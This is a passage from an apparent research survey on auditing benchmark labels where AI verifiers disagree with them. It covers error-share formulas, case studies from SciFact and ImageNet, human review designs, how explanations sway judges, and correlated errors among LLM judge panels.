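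The categories available to judges can affect the result as much as the choice of judges. Pietroń and colleagues asked their annotator to choose a label even for borderline sentences, and the annotator kept the original label for 115 of those 205 sentences. If they had put the borderline cases in a separate category, the share of model errors would have fallen from 80% to 53%, and only four cases would have counted clearly in GPT-5.2's favour. In the audit of database queries, 69% of the cases were marked as borderline in at least one of two labelling passes, so different categories could have changed that result considerably.

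Seo and colleagues went furthest in the other direction by defining ambiguity broadly. When ambiguous items are excluded, the verifiers were wrong in 68 of 185 disputes (37%) in their audit and 55 of 144 (38%) in Cao and colleagues' audit. The results of the two fact-verification audits are thus much closer than 20% and 33% suggest, although this may be partly luck because the audits selected their cases so differently.

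An audit that can attribute a disagreement only to label error or model error will misclassify cases where the claim itself is the problem. For example, Huang and colleagues thought some ExpertQA sentences should arguably never have had a factual label. Counting these as label errors would overstate the verifier's accuracy, and counting them as model errors would understate it.

### The share that independent errors would produce

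Even if everyone used the same method, the share would depend on how accurate the verifier and the labels are. Suppose a benchmark has two labels, a share p of its labels are wrong, and the verifier is wrong on a share v of the claims. Suppose also that the two kinds of error are independent. The verifier and the label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The label alone is wrong on p(1 − v) of the claims and the verifier alone on v(1 − p), so the share of disagreements caused by the label is:

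p(1 − v) / (p(1 − v) + v(1 − p))

| Verifier's error rate | Claims in dispute if 5% of labels are wrong | Share caused by the label | The same share if 10% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 17% | 31% |
| 10% | 14% | 32% | 50% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% | 68% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 84% | 92% |

Label quality is the same in every row of the third column, but the share of disagreements caused by wrong labels ranges from one sixth to five sixths. As verifiers improve, they make fewer mistakes but the wrong labels don't change, so those labels cause a growing share of the remaining disagreements. The results of auditing one verifier therefore don't apply to a better one on the same benchmark.

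The argument study resembles the first row. GPT-5.2 disagreed with about 22% of the labels, and the annotator sided with it in 20% of those cases. When both sides are about equally accurate, the split should be roughly even. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues found something close to this when the two language models that labelled their claims disagreed. A person who did not know which model had chosen which label agreed with GPT-5-mini in about 49% of these cases and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about 41%, and rejected both labels in the remaining 10%.

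The same reasoning shows how strongly selection can affect the result. If a verifier and a set of labels are each wrong 5% of the time, the labels cause half of the disagreements. Suppose we keep only the disagreements in which a second, weaker verifier matches the label. If the weaker one is wrong on 20% of claims, independently of the others, it will match a wrong label 20% of the time and a correct label 80% of the time. The labels then cause only 20% of the remaining disagreements, even though no labels have been corrected. With four or five answer options instead of two, a chance match with a wrong label would be even rarer. Saxena and colleagues' selection works this way.

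When several verifiers contradict a label, the label is more likely to be wrong than when only one does. If 5% of labels are wrong and a verifier errs on 20% of claims, the label is wrong in 17% of their disagreements. If three such verifiers with independent errors all contradict a label, the label is wrong 77% of the time. Berriche and colleagues required at least half of up to ten models to agree on the same alternative answer, and still found only 24% of those labels wrong. Weak models could explain part of this, but it is more likely that many of the models made the same mistakes.

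### When the verifier and the label share errors

Verifiers can share mistakes with annotators as well as with each other. Let s be the share of claims on which the verifier and the label are both wrong. On a benchmark with two labels, these claims count as agreements. The label alone is wrong on p − s of the claims and the verifier alone on v − s, which gives:

Share of disagreements caused by the label = (p − s) / (p + v − 2s)

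If the errors are independent, s equals pv and this reduces to the earlier formula. For p = 5% and v = 20%, s is then 1%, and label errors cause 17% of the disagreements. If the verifier and the label are instead both wrong on 3% of the claims, label errors cause disagreement on 2% of the claims and verifier errors on 17%, so the labels' share of disagreements falls to about 11%. When the verifier is more accurate than the labels, more shared errors raise the labels' share. With v = 1% and p still 5%, raising s from 0.05% to 0.5% increases that share from 84% to 90%.

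Shared errors therefore exaggerate any difference in accuracy, because they remove the same number from each side's error count. But they can't reverse it, so the side that is wrong in more of the disagreements is still less accurate. If Cao and colleagues' reviewers were mostly right, the agent was more accurate than the labels it was tested on. The alternative is that the agent's evidence persuaded the reviewers too easily.

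There is good reason to expect models and people to share errors. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with three people who had labelled the same texts. In the studies with the more reliable human labels, the models agreed with the third person on about 89% of the texts where the first two people agreed, and 66% where they didn't. Some of that drop would occur even with a perfect model, since the third person's answer is also harder to predict when the first two differ. But the drop still suggests that models and people have trouble with the same texts.

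*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* trained its small model on labels from the same source as the test labels, and acknowledges that both sets carry the same kind of error. This is another reason the model might share the test labels' errors, so the 11% of its mistakes that involve contested labels may understate how many test labels are wrong. The second labeller was also a language model and may have repeated some of the same errors.

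### Images that every classifier gets wrong

All of these audits use only disputed cases to estimate how often the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* measured label errors across all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. People had relabelled every image independently of any classifier's verdict, drawing a box around each noticeable object. The study counted an original label as wrong if no box contained an object of that class, and found that 11.1% of the labels were wrong by this standard.

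The study then looked at the 1,892 images where every one of 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels contradicted the label. Of those with a settled relabelling, 61% had a wrong label (69% under a second, older relabelling). Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so the classifiers may have named something else in the picture. Only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single object, the kind researchers hope to collect when they build a harder test from models' failures.

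The formula behind this result is:

θ = πc / f

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f is the share of images that all the classifiers miss, c is the share of wrongly labelled images that they all miss, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the images they all miss. With π = 11.1%, f = 3.75% and θ = 61%, c must be about 21%. By the same arithmetic, they all miss about 1.6% of correctly labelled images. A wrongly labelled image is about 13 times as likely as a correctly labelled one to be missed by every classifier.

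The value of c also shows how common shared errors are. Nearly four fifths of the wrong labels match the prediction of at least one of the 66 classifiers, so an audit of unanimous disagreements would miss them. Even a single classifier shares many of the annotators' mistakes. ResNet-50, a standard network, contradicted a quarter of the labels, and 28% of those labels were wrong. These make up about 63% of all the wrong labels, so the network must have reproduced more than a third of the annotators' errors. With a thousand possible classes, it would hardly ever match a wrong label by chance.

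Even when wrong labels are rare, they can account for a large share of the disagreements between a model and a benchmark. In CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, only 0.8% of the labels differ from the most common human answer. But the most accurate classifiers in the study make so few mistakes of their own that about half of the images left by the strictest selections are mislabelled. One selection left 13 images, seven of them mislabelled.

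A similar pattern appears where annotators disagree but no one has made a demonstrable error. For 19% of the questions in VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about images with ten human answers each, fewer than half of the annotators gave the official answer. Among questions that six models all failed, the share was 66%.

ImageNet-A is the exception. It consists of web photographs selected because ResNet-50 classifiers misclassified them. One annotator, who saw no model's output, checked a sample of 200 and reached a decision on 140. Of those, 10% had a wrong label, which is no higher than the rate in ImageNet itself, even though selecting photographs this way would be expected to pick up many wrong labels. The estimate is rough, because the rate for the whole sample ranges from 7% if all 60 undecided images are labelled correctly to 37% if none are.

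One reason is that ImageNet-A uses only 200 of the thousand classes. The study applied a version of its selection rule to ImageNet images whose correct labels were known, and the rule kept 2.3% of them. The study predicted from the pattern in other selections that 60.4% of the kept images would have wrong labels, but only 24.1% did. When the classifier could choose among all thousand classes, the same rule kept 6.9% of a comparable set, and 28% of those had wrong labels. Limiting the classifier to 200 classes made the selection look much stricter without making it better at picking out wrong labels.

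That still leaves a gap between 24% and 10%. For ImageNet-A, people went through the misclassified photographs and kept only clear images of a single object. The study did not reproduce this step, which probably removed many of the wrong labels. AdVQA, a collection of questions chosen because they fooled models, is consistent with this explanation. It also excludes questions that annotators considered invalid, and only 10.5% of its answers are disputed, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2.

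## What gold rationales can and cannot settle

Most of the auditors in these studies had to work out for themselves why an annotator had chosen a label. If a benchmark records a gold rationale, auditors can work in two steps. First they check whether the recorded evidence supports the label. If it does, they decide whether that evidence or the verifier's is stronger. The first step requires no searching and no knowledge of the verifier's verdict. Audit-then-Score uses rationales only for the second step.

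### How SciFact records its evidence

SciFact's annotators compared one claim with one abstract at a time. If they chose "supports" or "refutes", Wadden and colleagues required them to mark every set of sentences that would justify the label on its own. About 94% of these rationales are single sentences, and none is longer than three. Roughly 44% of the abstracts with evidence contain two or three separate rationales, so a label can still be justified if one of them is rejected. Annotators agreed on which sentences to mark (kappa 0.71) almost as well as they agreed on the labels.

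The claim writers worked from sentences in which one paper cites another, and they didn't see the cited abstract, so they couldn't copy its wording. But a citing sentence usually condenses a whole study into a few words and can easily lose a qualification. The annotator then has to decide whether an abstract with a narrow finding supports a broad claim. An expert in language processing created the refuted claims by rewriting existing claims as their opposites.

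### Two steps applied to 29 disagreements

Huang and colleagues tested DeepFact-Eval, their literature-searching verifier, on 188 claims from SciFact's validation set, leaving out the claims whose abstracts had no evidence either way. The verifier matched the label on 159 claims and contradicted it on 29.

The researchers first judged that the abstract did not justify the recorded verdict in 12 of the 29 cases. They gave the other 17 to experts in the nearest field, who compared SciFact's rationale and abstract with the verifier's explanation and an abstract it had retrieved, without knowing where either pair came from. The experts preferred SciFact's side in six cases and the verifier's in four, and could not settle the other seven.

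One of the disputed claims, "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer", is labelled "supports". CHEK2 is a gene that helps cells repair damaged DNA. The evidence comes from *Linkage Disequilibrium Mapping of CHEK2* (Einarsdóttir, Humphreys and colleagues, 2006), which compared 1,577 Swedish women who had breast cancer with 1,513 who didn't and found no convincing link between the disease and common variants of the gene. A rare variant called 1100delC was present in 0.7% of the patients and 0.4% of the other women. Its carriers had about 2.3 times the odds of breast cancer, but there were so few of them that the 95% interval ran from 0.99 to 5.15.

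The claim leaves out the word "common" and so extends the result to the whole gene. According to the abstract's background section, earlier research had already established a role for CHEK2 in breast cancer. A later review, *Genetic Basis of Breast and Ovarian Cancer*, classifies it as a moderate-risk gene and puts the risk from its most common truncating variants at more than twice the normal level. The verifier was right to reject the claim, as anyone who had read the whole abstract could have seen.

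The ADHD claim differs because its abstract, from a 2011 study, does support the label. The verifier's case rests on later work such as *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Medications and Long-Term Risk of Cardiovascular Diseases*. There, people who had taken the medication for three to five years had 1.72 times the odds of high blood pressure and 1.65 times the odds of arterial disease, compared with non-users. After more than five years, the odds ratio for arterial disease was 1.49, with a confidence interval that included 1.

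These outcomes are broader than the serious events in the claim, so they don't refute it. *Risk of Cardiovascular Diseases Associated With Medications Used in Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, a meta-analysis of 19 observational studies with more than 3.9 million participants, found no statistically significant link with cardiovascular events in any age group, although, according to the paper, long-term risk needs more evidence. Rereading the rationale wouldn't have turned up the newer research, which makes the claim's unqualified "do not increase" look too confident but doesn't show that the label is wrong.

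The third claim, "Bone marrow cells contribute to adult macrophage compartments", is labelled "refutes". Macrophages are immune cells found in most tissues. The rationale describes bone marrow transplants after which the recipient's own macrophages multiplied when the donor's cells developed poorly, which suggests that the donor marrow contributed little in that setting. But the claim names no tissue or setting, so it is true if marrow cells contribute anywhere. Huang and colleagues relabelled it as true because the benchmark label generalised from one context to all of them. An expert may well have written the claim by reversing another. If so, the original claim, that bone marrow cells do not contribute, was too broad, and its reversal needs only one example to be true.

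### A label tied to one document

For 1,278 of SciFact's 1,409 claims, the annotators read only one cited abstract. The benchmark has no claim that one abstract supports and another refutes, but Wadden and colleagues found such conflicts when they ran their system on the COVID-19 literature. For the claim that coronavirus patients had responded well to the antiviral combination lopinavir/ritonavir, the system retrieved one abstract reporting that the amount of virus fell after treatment and another reporting that the treatment had failed. A rationale from either abstract would justify the label based on that abstract.

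Annotating more documents helps with this. *SciFact-Open* (2022) took 279 claims from SciFact's test set and had professional annotators judge them against a new pool of abstracts. But each label still applies to one claim paired with one abstract, so someone has to weigh the abstracts against each other to reach a verdict on the claim itself.

### Reworking the 94.7%

After the audit, Huang and colleagues estimated DeepFact-Eval's accuracy on SciFact at 94.7%, up from 84.6%. They started with the 159 agreements and credited the verifier with all 12 claims whose evidence didn't fit the label. Experts had preferred the verifier's verdict 4 times in 10, and applying that rate to all 17 remaining disputes added about seven more, for a total of 178 out of 188.

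Crediting the 12 claims is the larger problem. A faulty rationale does not prove the label false, since an annotator can record a correct verdict and attach the wrong sentence to it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues, who worked with annotators' explanations, allowed for this by keeping a label if at least one person who gave it still stood by an explanation. The first step of the SciFact audit established only that the abstract didn't justify the verdict. Under SciFact's guidelines, most such pairs should presumably have the third label, for abstracts without enough evidence. Huang and colleagues had excluded pairs with that label from the test. By that reasoning, the 12 claims should also be excluded, not counted in the verifier's favor.

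Extending the 4-in-10 rate to the seven cases the experts could not settle matters less, because it adds only about three claims. It is still doubtful, because the experts' difficulty with those cases suggests that they differ from the ten that were settled. Ten cases is also a very small sample, so a result of 4 in 10 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

The accuracy depends on how one treats these cases:

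| Treatment of the 29 disagreements | Verdicts counted as right | Claims counted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All count against the verifier | 159 | 188 | 84.6% |
| Credit only the 4 that experts decided for it | 163 | 188 | 86.7% |
| Credit the 4 and the 12 with misaligned evidence | 175 | 188 | 93.1% |
| Published estimate | 178 | 188 | 94.7% |
| Credit the 4 and exclude the 19 unsettled cases | 163 | 169 | 96.4% |

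The 86.7% figure is too low because it counts every unsettled case as a verifier error. Counting the CHEK2 claim alone as correct would add about half a point. The 96.4% figure is probably too high. Excluding the 19 unsettled cases assumes that the verifier did as well on them as on the other 169 claims, but the experts sided with it in only four of the ten disputes they settled.

A fairer approach is to drop the 12 misaligned claims and keep the seven the experts couldn't settle. This gives 92.6% if the verifier was wrong on all seven and 96.6% if it was right on all of them. The published estimate falls inside this range, though the argument for it is weak.

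All of these figures depend on the 159 agreements being sound, and nobody checked them. The scoring also merged "inconclusive" with "contradictory", so the verifier got credit for a refuted claim even when it had found nothing to refute it.

### Two benchmarks without usable rationales

Huang and colleagues had to skip the first step for ExpertQA and Factcheck-Bench. They tested 200 claims from each, and DeepFact-Eval contradicted 90 of the ExpertQA labels and 36 of the Factcheck-Bench labels.

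For ExpertQA, the researchers set aside the 14 sentences that arguably had nothing to verify. They drew 30 of the other 76 at random and gave them to experts, who saw neither the label nor the verifier's verdict but could use search engines and language models. The experts agreed with the verifier on 28 and with the label on two. In one case, annotators had accepted a definition of an in-memory database as one that stays entirely in the application's memory and doesn't save data to disk, but many such databases do save data to disk.

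The result is strong evidence that many of the disputed labels are wrong, but the 45% disagreement rate is a poor guide to ExpertQA as a whole because the researchers sampled equal numbers of each label, 100 sentences labelled "definitely correct" and 100 labelled "definitely incorrect". If 950 of 1,000 sentences were true and annotators mislabelled 3% of the true sentences and 3% of the false ones, they would mark about 77 sentences as incorrect, and about 28 of those, or 37%, would be true. In a sample with equal numbers of both labels, more than 18% of the labels would then be wrong, six times the rate in the full set.

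For Factcheck-Bench, the researchers did the re-annotation themselves and attributed 32 of the 36 disagreements to annotation noise, which included subjective and ambiguous claims as well as wrong labels. Some of the labels are easy to reject without a rationale. For example, the annotators accepted a claim that the US Supreme Court's decision in *NYSRPA v. Bruen* was seen as a setback for supporters of gun rights, although the court had struck down a New York restriction on carrying guns.

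Huang and colleagues sorted the results for all three benchmarks into agreement, annotation divergence and likely model error. A disagreement counts as a likely model error only if re-annotation confirms the gold label. The counts below use their method of extrapolating from the examined cases to the rest.

| Benchmark | Claims | Agreement | Annotation divergence | Likely model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
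| SciFact | 188 | 159 | 19 | 10 |
| ExpertQA | 200 | 110 | 85 | 5 |
| Factcheck-Bench | 200 | 164 | 32 | 4 |

For ExpertQA and Factcheck-Bench, annotation divergence includes disputes that the researchers couldn't settle conclusively because there was no rationale. For SciFact, they instead divided the seven unsettled cases between divergence and model error in the same proportion as the ten settled ones. If they had also counted those seven as divergence, SciFact would have 23 divergences and six model errors.

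They used this audit to raise the verifier's estimated accuracy on Factcheck-Bench from 82.0% to 93.0%, but they don't show the calculation. Crediting the verifier for all 32 divergences would give 196 of 200, or 98%, and excluding them would give 164 of 168, or 97.6%. To reach 93.0%, or 186 of 200, they would have to credit it for 22 of the 36 disagreements. Perhaps they credited only the claims on which they thought the verifier was right, and counted ten subjective or ambiguous ones against it. That would be reasonable, and stricter than their choice for SciFact.

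The experts favoured the label in six of the ten settled SciFact cases, but in only two of the 30 ExpertQA cases. SciFact's labels may be better. Another likely reason is that SciFact's annotators left rationales showing their evidence, which the experts could read. The original annotator's reasons are lost in ExpertQA, so an expert who rechecks a claim has to search for evidence and will often find the same pages the verifier found. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving the SciFact disputes to two groups of experts and withholding the rationales from one group.

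Factcheck-Bench might also have let an auditor take a partial first step by checking whether the evidence snippets that Wang and colleagues recorded fit the final verdict.

### Automatic checks

A program can also carry out the first step. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, developed a suitable check, although they used it on verifiers' verdicts and took the gold labels as correct. They were concerned about verifiers that reach the right verdict from evidence that doesn't justify it, such as a passage about the right event on the wrong date. Their measure, the Warranted Supports Proportion (WSP), applies to the claims that a verifier marks "supported":

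WSP = "supported" verdicts whose cited evidence entails the claim / all "supported" verdicts

A natural language inference model called DeBERTa decides whether the evidence entails the claim. A verdict without a usable quotation counts as a failure.

Dey and Collomosse tested the check by running it on the gold evidence sentences from FEVER and SciFact. They took 2,036 "supported" verdicts from three language models and treated a verdict as justified if the gold label was also "supported". This is close to what an auditor of gold labels would do.

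| Benchmark | Verdicts | Justified verdicts that pass | Unjustified verdicts that pass | Passing verdicts that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 1,695 | 83.2% | 6.0% | 97.7% |
| SciFact | 341 | 59.6% | 2.9% | 98.8% |
| Both | 2,036 | 79.0% | 5.6% | 97.8% |

When the evidence passes the check, it almost certainly supports the claim by the benchmark's standard. A failure is a much weaker sign that the evidence is inadequate, because the check also fails about 40% of justified SciFact verdicts. Suppose 100 claims are labeled "supports" and ten of them have inadequate evidence. At the SciFact rates, the check would fail nearly all of those ten and about 36 of the 90 with adequate evidence. An auditor looking for the bad rationales would then have to read about 46 instead of all 100.

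Real mismatches would probably be harder to catch than the ones in this test. The test's unjustified verdicts concerned claims that the benchmarks don't label "supported", and a sentence that contradicts a claim is easier to recognise than one that, as in the CHEK2 case, falls slightly short of supporting it. The choice of model also matters, since 15.9% of the unjustified SciFact verdicts passed when Dey and Collomosse used MiniCheck, compared with 2.9% when they used DeBERTa.

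The same caution applies when researchers use the check to judge verifiers. With a simple prompt, Gemma 2 9B was 88.7% accurate on FEVER, but its cited evidence passed the check for only 49.7% of its "supported" verdicts. This doesn't mean that half of those verdicts lacked support, because across the three models, the check passed only 62% of the FEVER verdicts that matched the gold labels under the simple prompt. Dey and Collomosse therefore recommend using WSP to compare systems, not as an absolute measure.

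They also found that evidence has to be compared with the whole claim. When Gemma split FEVER claims into who, what, when, where, why and how, and looked for evidence on each part, its accuracy fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. Accuracy rose to 78.7% when the model then compared the quotations with the full claim. Splitting can also make evidence look stronger than it is, because different documents may each support one part of a claim even if no single event matches the whole claim.

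The check takes little effort, so a benchmark's makers could run it on every label that has a rationale, including those that no verifier disputes. This would begin to fill the gap in the SciFact audit, where nobody examined the evidence behind the 159 agreements. Reviewers could start with the labels that have the lowest entailment scores. On SciFact, a randomly chosen justified verdict scored higher than a randomly chosen unjustified one about 90% of the time, so the ranking is more informative than the pass rate suggests.

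No check of this kind can find evidence that the annotators left out. Dey and Collomosse use the term "undercutter" for context that defeats evidence that looks sufficient on its own. In the CHEK2 study, the finding on common variants looks more like support for the claim without the figures for 1100delC. A program that processes whole abstracts might pick up those figures, but it would still pass the ADHD label, because the studies that cast doubt on that label appeared years after the abstract.

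## Who should judge the disputed cases, and what they should see

Automatic checks can reduce the number of disputes, but someone still has to judge the rest. The outcome depends partly on what the judge sees, and researchers have used three main designs.

In fresh labelling, judges get only the claim and either its evidence or the means to search for evidence. In a blind comparison, they choose between two rationales without knowing which one came from the benchmark, as the experts did for SciFact. In open review, they see the old label and the verifier's verdict and reasons.

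| Design | What it guards against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh labelling | Deference to the label or to the verifier's argument | More time, and judges may miss evidence that the verifier found |
| Blind comparison | Favouring a side because of its source | The benchmark needs rationales, and a persuasive wrong one can still win |
| Open review | Overlooking the verifier's evidence | Judges may adopt the verifier's mistakes along with its evidence |

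Huang and colleagues' experts became more accurate on hidden test claims (from 60.8% to 90.9%) as they reviewed agents' arguments, so showing judges nothing is not automatically the safest choice. Hiding who wrote each rationale can also fail. An annotator's rationale is often a single sentence from an abstract, while a verifier's tends to be longer, so judges can probably guess which is which.

### An open review of hallucination labels

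*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* used open review on two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C (235 items) and SummEval (1,600 items). Each label records whether the summary contains a hallucination, meaning something the article doesn't support. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every summary, gave a reason and quoted the first unsupported words they found. At least one of them contradicted the label on 41 items in QAGS-C and 242 in SummEval.

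Two of the researchers reviewed all 41 conflicts from QAGS-C and the first 100 from SummEval. They worked separately, but each saw the original label and both models' reasons and quotations. They also applied their own definitions of hallucination, so a changed label doesn't necessarily mean the old one was wrong under the benchmark's guidelines.

The two researchers at first disagreed on 5 of the QAGS-C items and 17 of the SummEval items. They discussed these and settled any remaining disagreements by a majority vote among five labels: their own two, the original one and the two models' verdicts. The researchers' votes cancelled each other out, so if the two models agreed with each other, they decided the result by three votes to two.

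| Model and dataset | Accuracy on the original labels | Accuracy after the review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, QAGS-C | 86.0% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, QAGS-C | 87.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini, SummEval | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SummEval | 86.9% | 90.7% |

The gains range from 2.3 to 8.5 points. The SummEval figures are estimates, because the researchers assumed that the 142 conflicts they had not reviewed would turn out like the first 100. Their counts imply larger gains than they report. In the 100 reviewed conflicts, verdicts that matched the label rose from 27 to 65 for GPT-5 Mini and from 10 to 82 for Gemini. The same rates of increase across all 242 conflicts would add about 5.7 and 10.9 points, not the reported 2.3 and 3.8.

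The reviewers accepted the models' verdict much more often when the models reported a hallucination than when they reported none. On 44 of the reviewed items, both models reported a hallucination that the label didn't record, and the final label matched their verdict on 43. On another 40, both models found the summary consistent although the original label didn't, and the final label matched their verdict on only 27. The reviewers had quoted words to check only when a model reported a hallucination. Those quotations may have revealed real errors that the annotators had missed, or they may have made harmless wording look suspicious. To find out which, the researchers would have needed a second group to review the same summaries without the models' output.

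### The effect of showing a model's answer

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) did include such a control group in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, although their task was more subjective. They recruited 410 crowd workers to assign themes to quotations from community conversations. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 quotations about COVID-19 and vaccination, choosing from 20 themes. Some worked unaided, and others saw GPT-4's suggestions. A theme went into the answer key if three of the five chose it.

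GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided workers' labels and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same in both cases. The theme "basing decisions on data" appeared in 4 quotations according to the unaided labels and 19 according to the assisted ones. The suggestions did not save any time, and telling the workers that they came from an AI made little difference.

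The suggestions also made the workers agree more. Only 8% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked were chosen by all five workers when they had no help, compared with 38% when the interface highlighted GPT-4's choices in advance. So agreement between people who have seen the same suggestion is weak evidence that they are right. This also applies to the two reviewers in the hallucination study, although crowd workers interpreting conversations may be easier to sway than researchers who can check a summary against an article.

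*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels speakers' attributes from text, offers a compromise. Annotators judged the items themselves before seeing the model's output, and an expert later adjudicated items chosen mainly for disagreement. The model identified some cases that annotators had overlooked, such as "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker is vegetarian. Because the first judgments stay on record, researchers who use this design can also count how often people change their minds after seeing the model's answer.

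### When the explanation is wrong

A verifier's explanations can help people judge a claim or mislead them. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured both effects on claims deliberately written to be hard to check. They divided 80 crowd workers into five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. ChatGPT wrote the explanations from retrieved Wikipedia passages and gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table gives the workers' accuracy.

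| What people saw with the claim | ChatGPT's explanation was right | ChatGPT's explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people did about as well with the explanation (74%) as with the passages (73%), and they took one minute per claim rather than two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had seen neither. Showing the passages along with the explanation did not significantly improve results, even though people spent 2.7 minutes per claim.

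Disputed cases are harder to judge than ordinary claims because the verifier is wrong more often. Based on the figures in the table, people would judge better with passages than with a one-sided explanation when the verifier is wrong in more than about 30% of disputes. Arguments for both sides would also be better than a one-sided explanation when it is wrong in more than 40%. These thresholds are rough because the groups were small and individual accuracy varied a lot. Seven of the ten audits compared earlier found the verifier wrong in more than 30% of cases.

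Reading arguments for both sides resembles a blind comparison, except that one model wrote both. It made people rely less on ChatGPT, but some were misled because ChatGPT could argue well for a false claim. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager. He ranks fifth, but the argument for the claim repeated that he ranks third, and some people believed it. In about 42% of their written reasons, people said they had chosen the side with the stronger argument. A judge in a blind comparison can be misled in the same way, so it helps to provide the sources along with the rationales.

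Later studies mostly confirm that explanations make people rely more on wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found the same effect, but people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones and did not meaningfully improve average accuracy.

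The effect was weaker when people could easily open the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims each, with an AI system's verdict and two source documents they could open with one click. People accepted 39.5% of the wrong verdicts when an explanation justified them and 35.5% when there was none, and the explanations had no significant effect on reliance. But explanations did make people check less. Of the participants who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of those who saw one. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, so the study doesn't measure how accurately they would have labelled the claims.

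### Using a model only to choose the cases

Auditors can also have a model flag suspicious items but hide its reasons from the people who judge those items. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* tested part of this approach on its two logic benchmarks. Two reviewers with training in logic checked all 375 items without seeing the evaluated models' answers. Each reviewed half of the items, then cross-checked the other's half. For 9.1% of the FOLIO items and 7% of the MALLS items, they initially disagreed about whether a formula was correct, and they settled these cases by discussion.

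| | FOLIO (275 items) | MALLS (100 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 117 | 42 |
| of which errors of syntax | 29 | 3 |
| of which errors of meaning | 88 | 39 |
| Ambiguous sentence | 49 | 51 |
| Ambiguous sentence and wrong formula | 37 | 19 |

The last row shows that a claim can be both ambiguous and wrongly labeled. An audit that puts each case in a single category would miss one of the two problems. Gemma 4 gained more from the corrections than any other model tested, but its answers can't have persuaded the reviewers, who never saw them.

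The researchers then simulated an audit that required less checking. Gemma classified each formula as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and rewrote those it doubted. A simulated reviewer who made no mistakes checked the uncertain items first, then those classified as incorrect. Accuracy reached 90% after this reviewer had checked about 20% of FOLIO or 5% of MALLS. Reviewing the original items in random order would have required checking 76% of either dataset to reach the same accuracy.

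Much of this saving comes from accepting Gemma's own rewrites. Only 57.5% of the FOLIO formulas were correct at the start, so reaching 90% means fixing almost a third of the dataset. A reviewer who checks a fifth of the items can fix at most a fifth, so Gemma's unreviewed rewrites must have fixed at least another eighth. In MALLS, they must account for at least 27 of the 32 points gained. An answer key made this way would be a poor basis for scoring Gemma. If people wrote every correction and the model only chose the order of review, they would have to check at least 32.5% of FOLIO, which would still be less than half the work of an unguided review.

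### Panels of models as judges

Language models often make the same mistakes, so a majority vote among several of them is a less reliable way to judge a dispute than it would be if their mistakes were unrelated, though it avoids most of the human work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

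Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information such a panel contains:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 natural language inference items from ChaosNLI, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. This gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, adding more judges could never raise this above about 2.6. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of these, compared with roughly 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent.

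Some of this correlation may come from the labels. If a gold label is wrong, every competent judge will contradict it, and the scoring will count this as a shared error. Kohli used the majority choice of 100 crowd workers as the right answer, which may be little more than the most popular reading when an item is contested. But even on items where at least 80% of the workers agreed, the nine judges amounted to only 2.7 independent votes, and on a different task with fixed answers they amounted to 2.0. Human panels did about twice as well as the models, although Kohli estimated their figure by drawing labels from the pooled crowd results, not by following individual people.

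Forecasting avoids the problem of wrong labels because later events settle the answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It cites earlier research in which the correlation between human forecasters' errors was usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may not be enough. If two models wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is:

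FA = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

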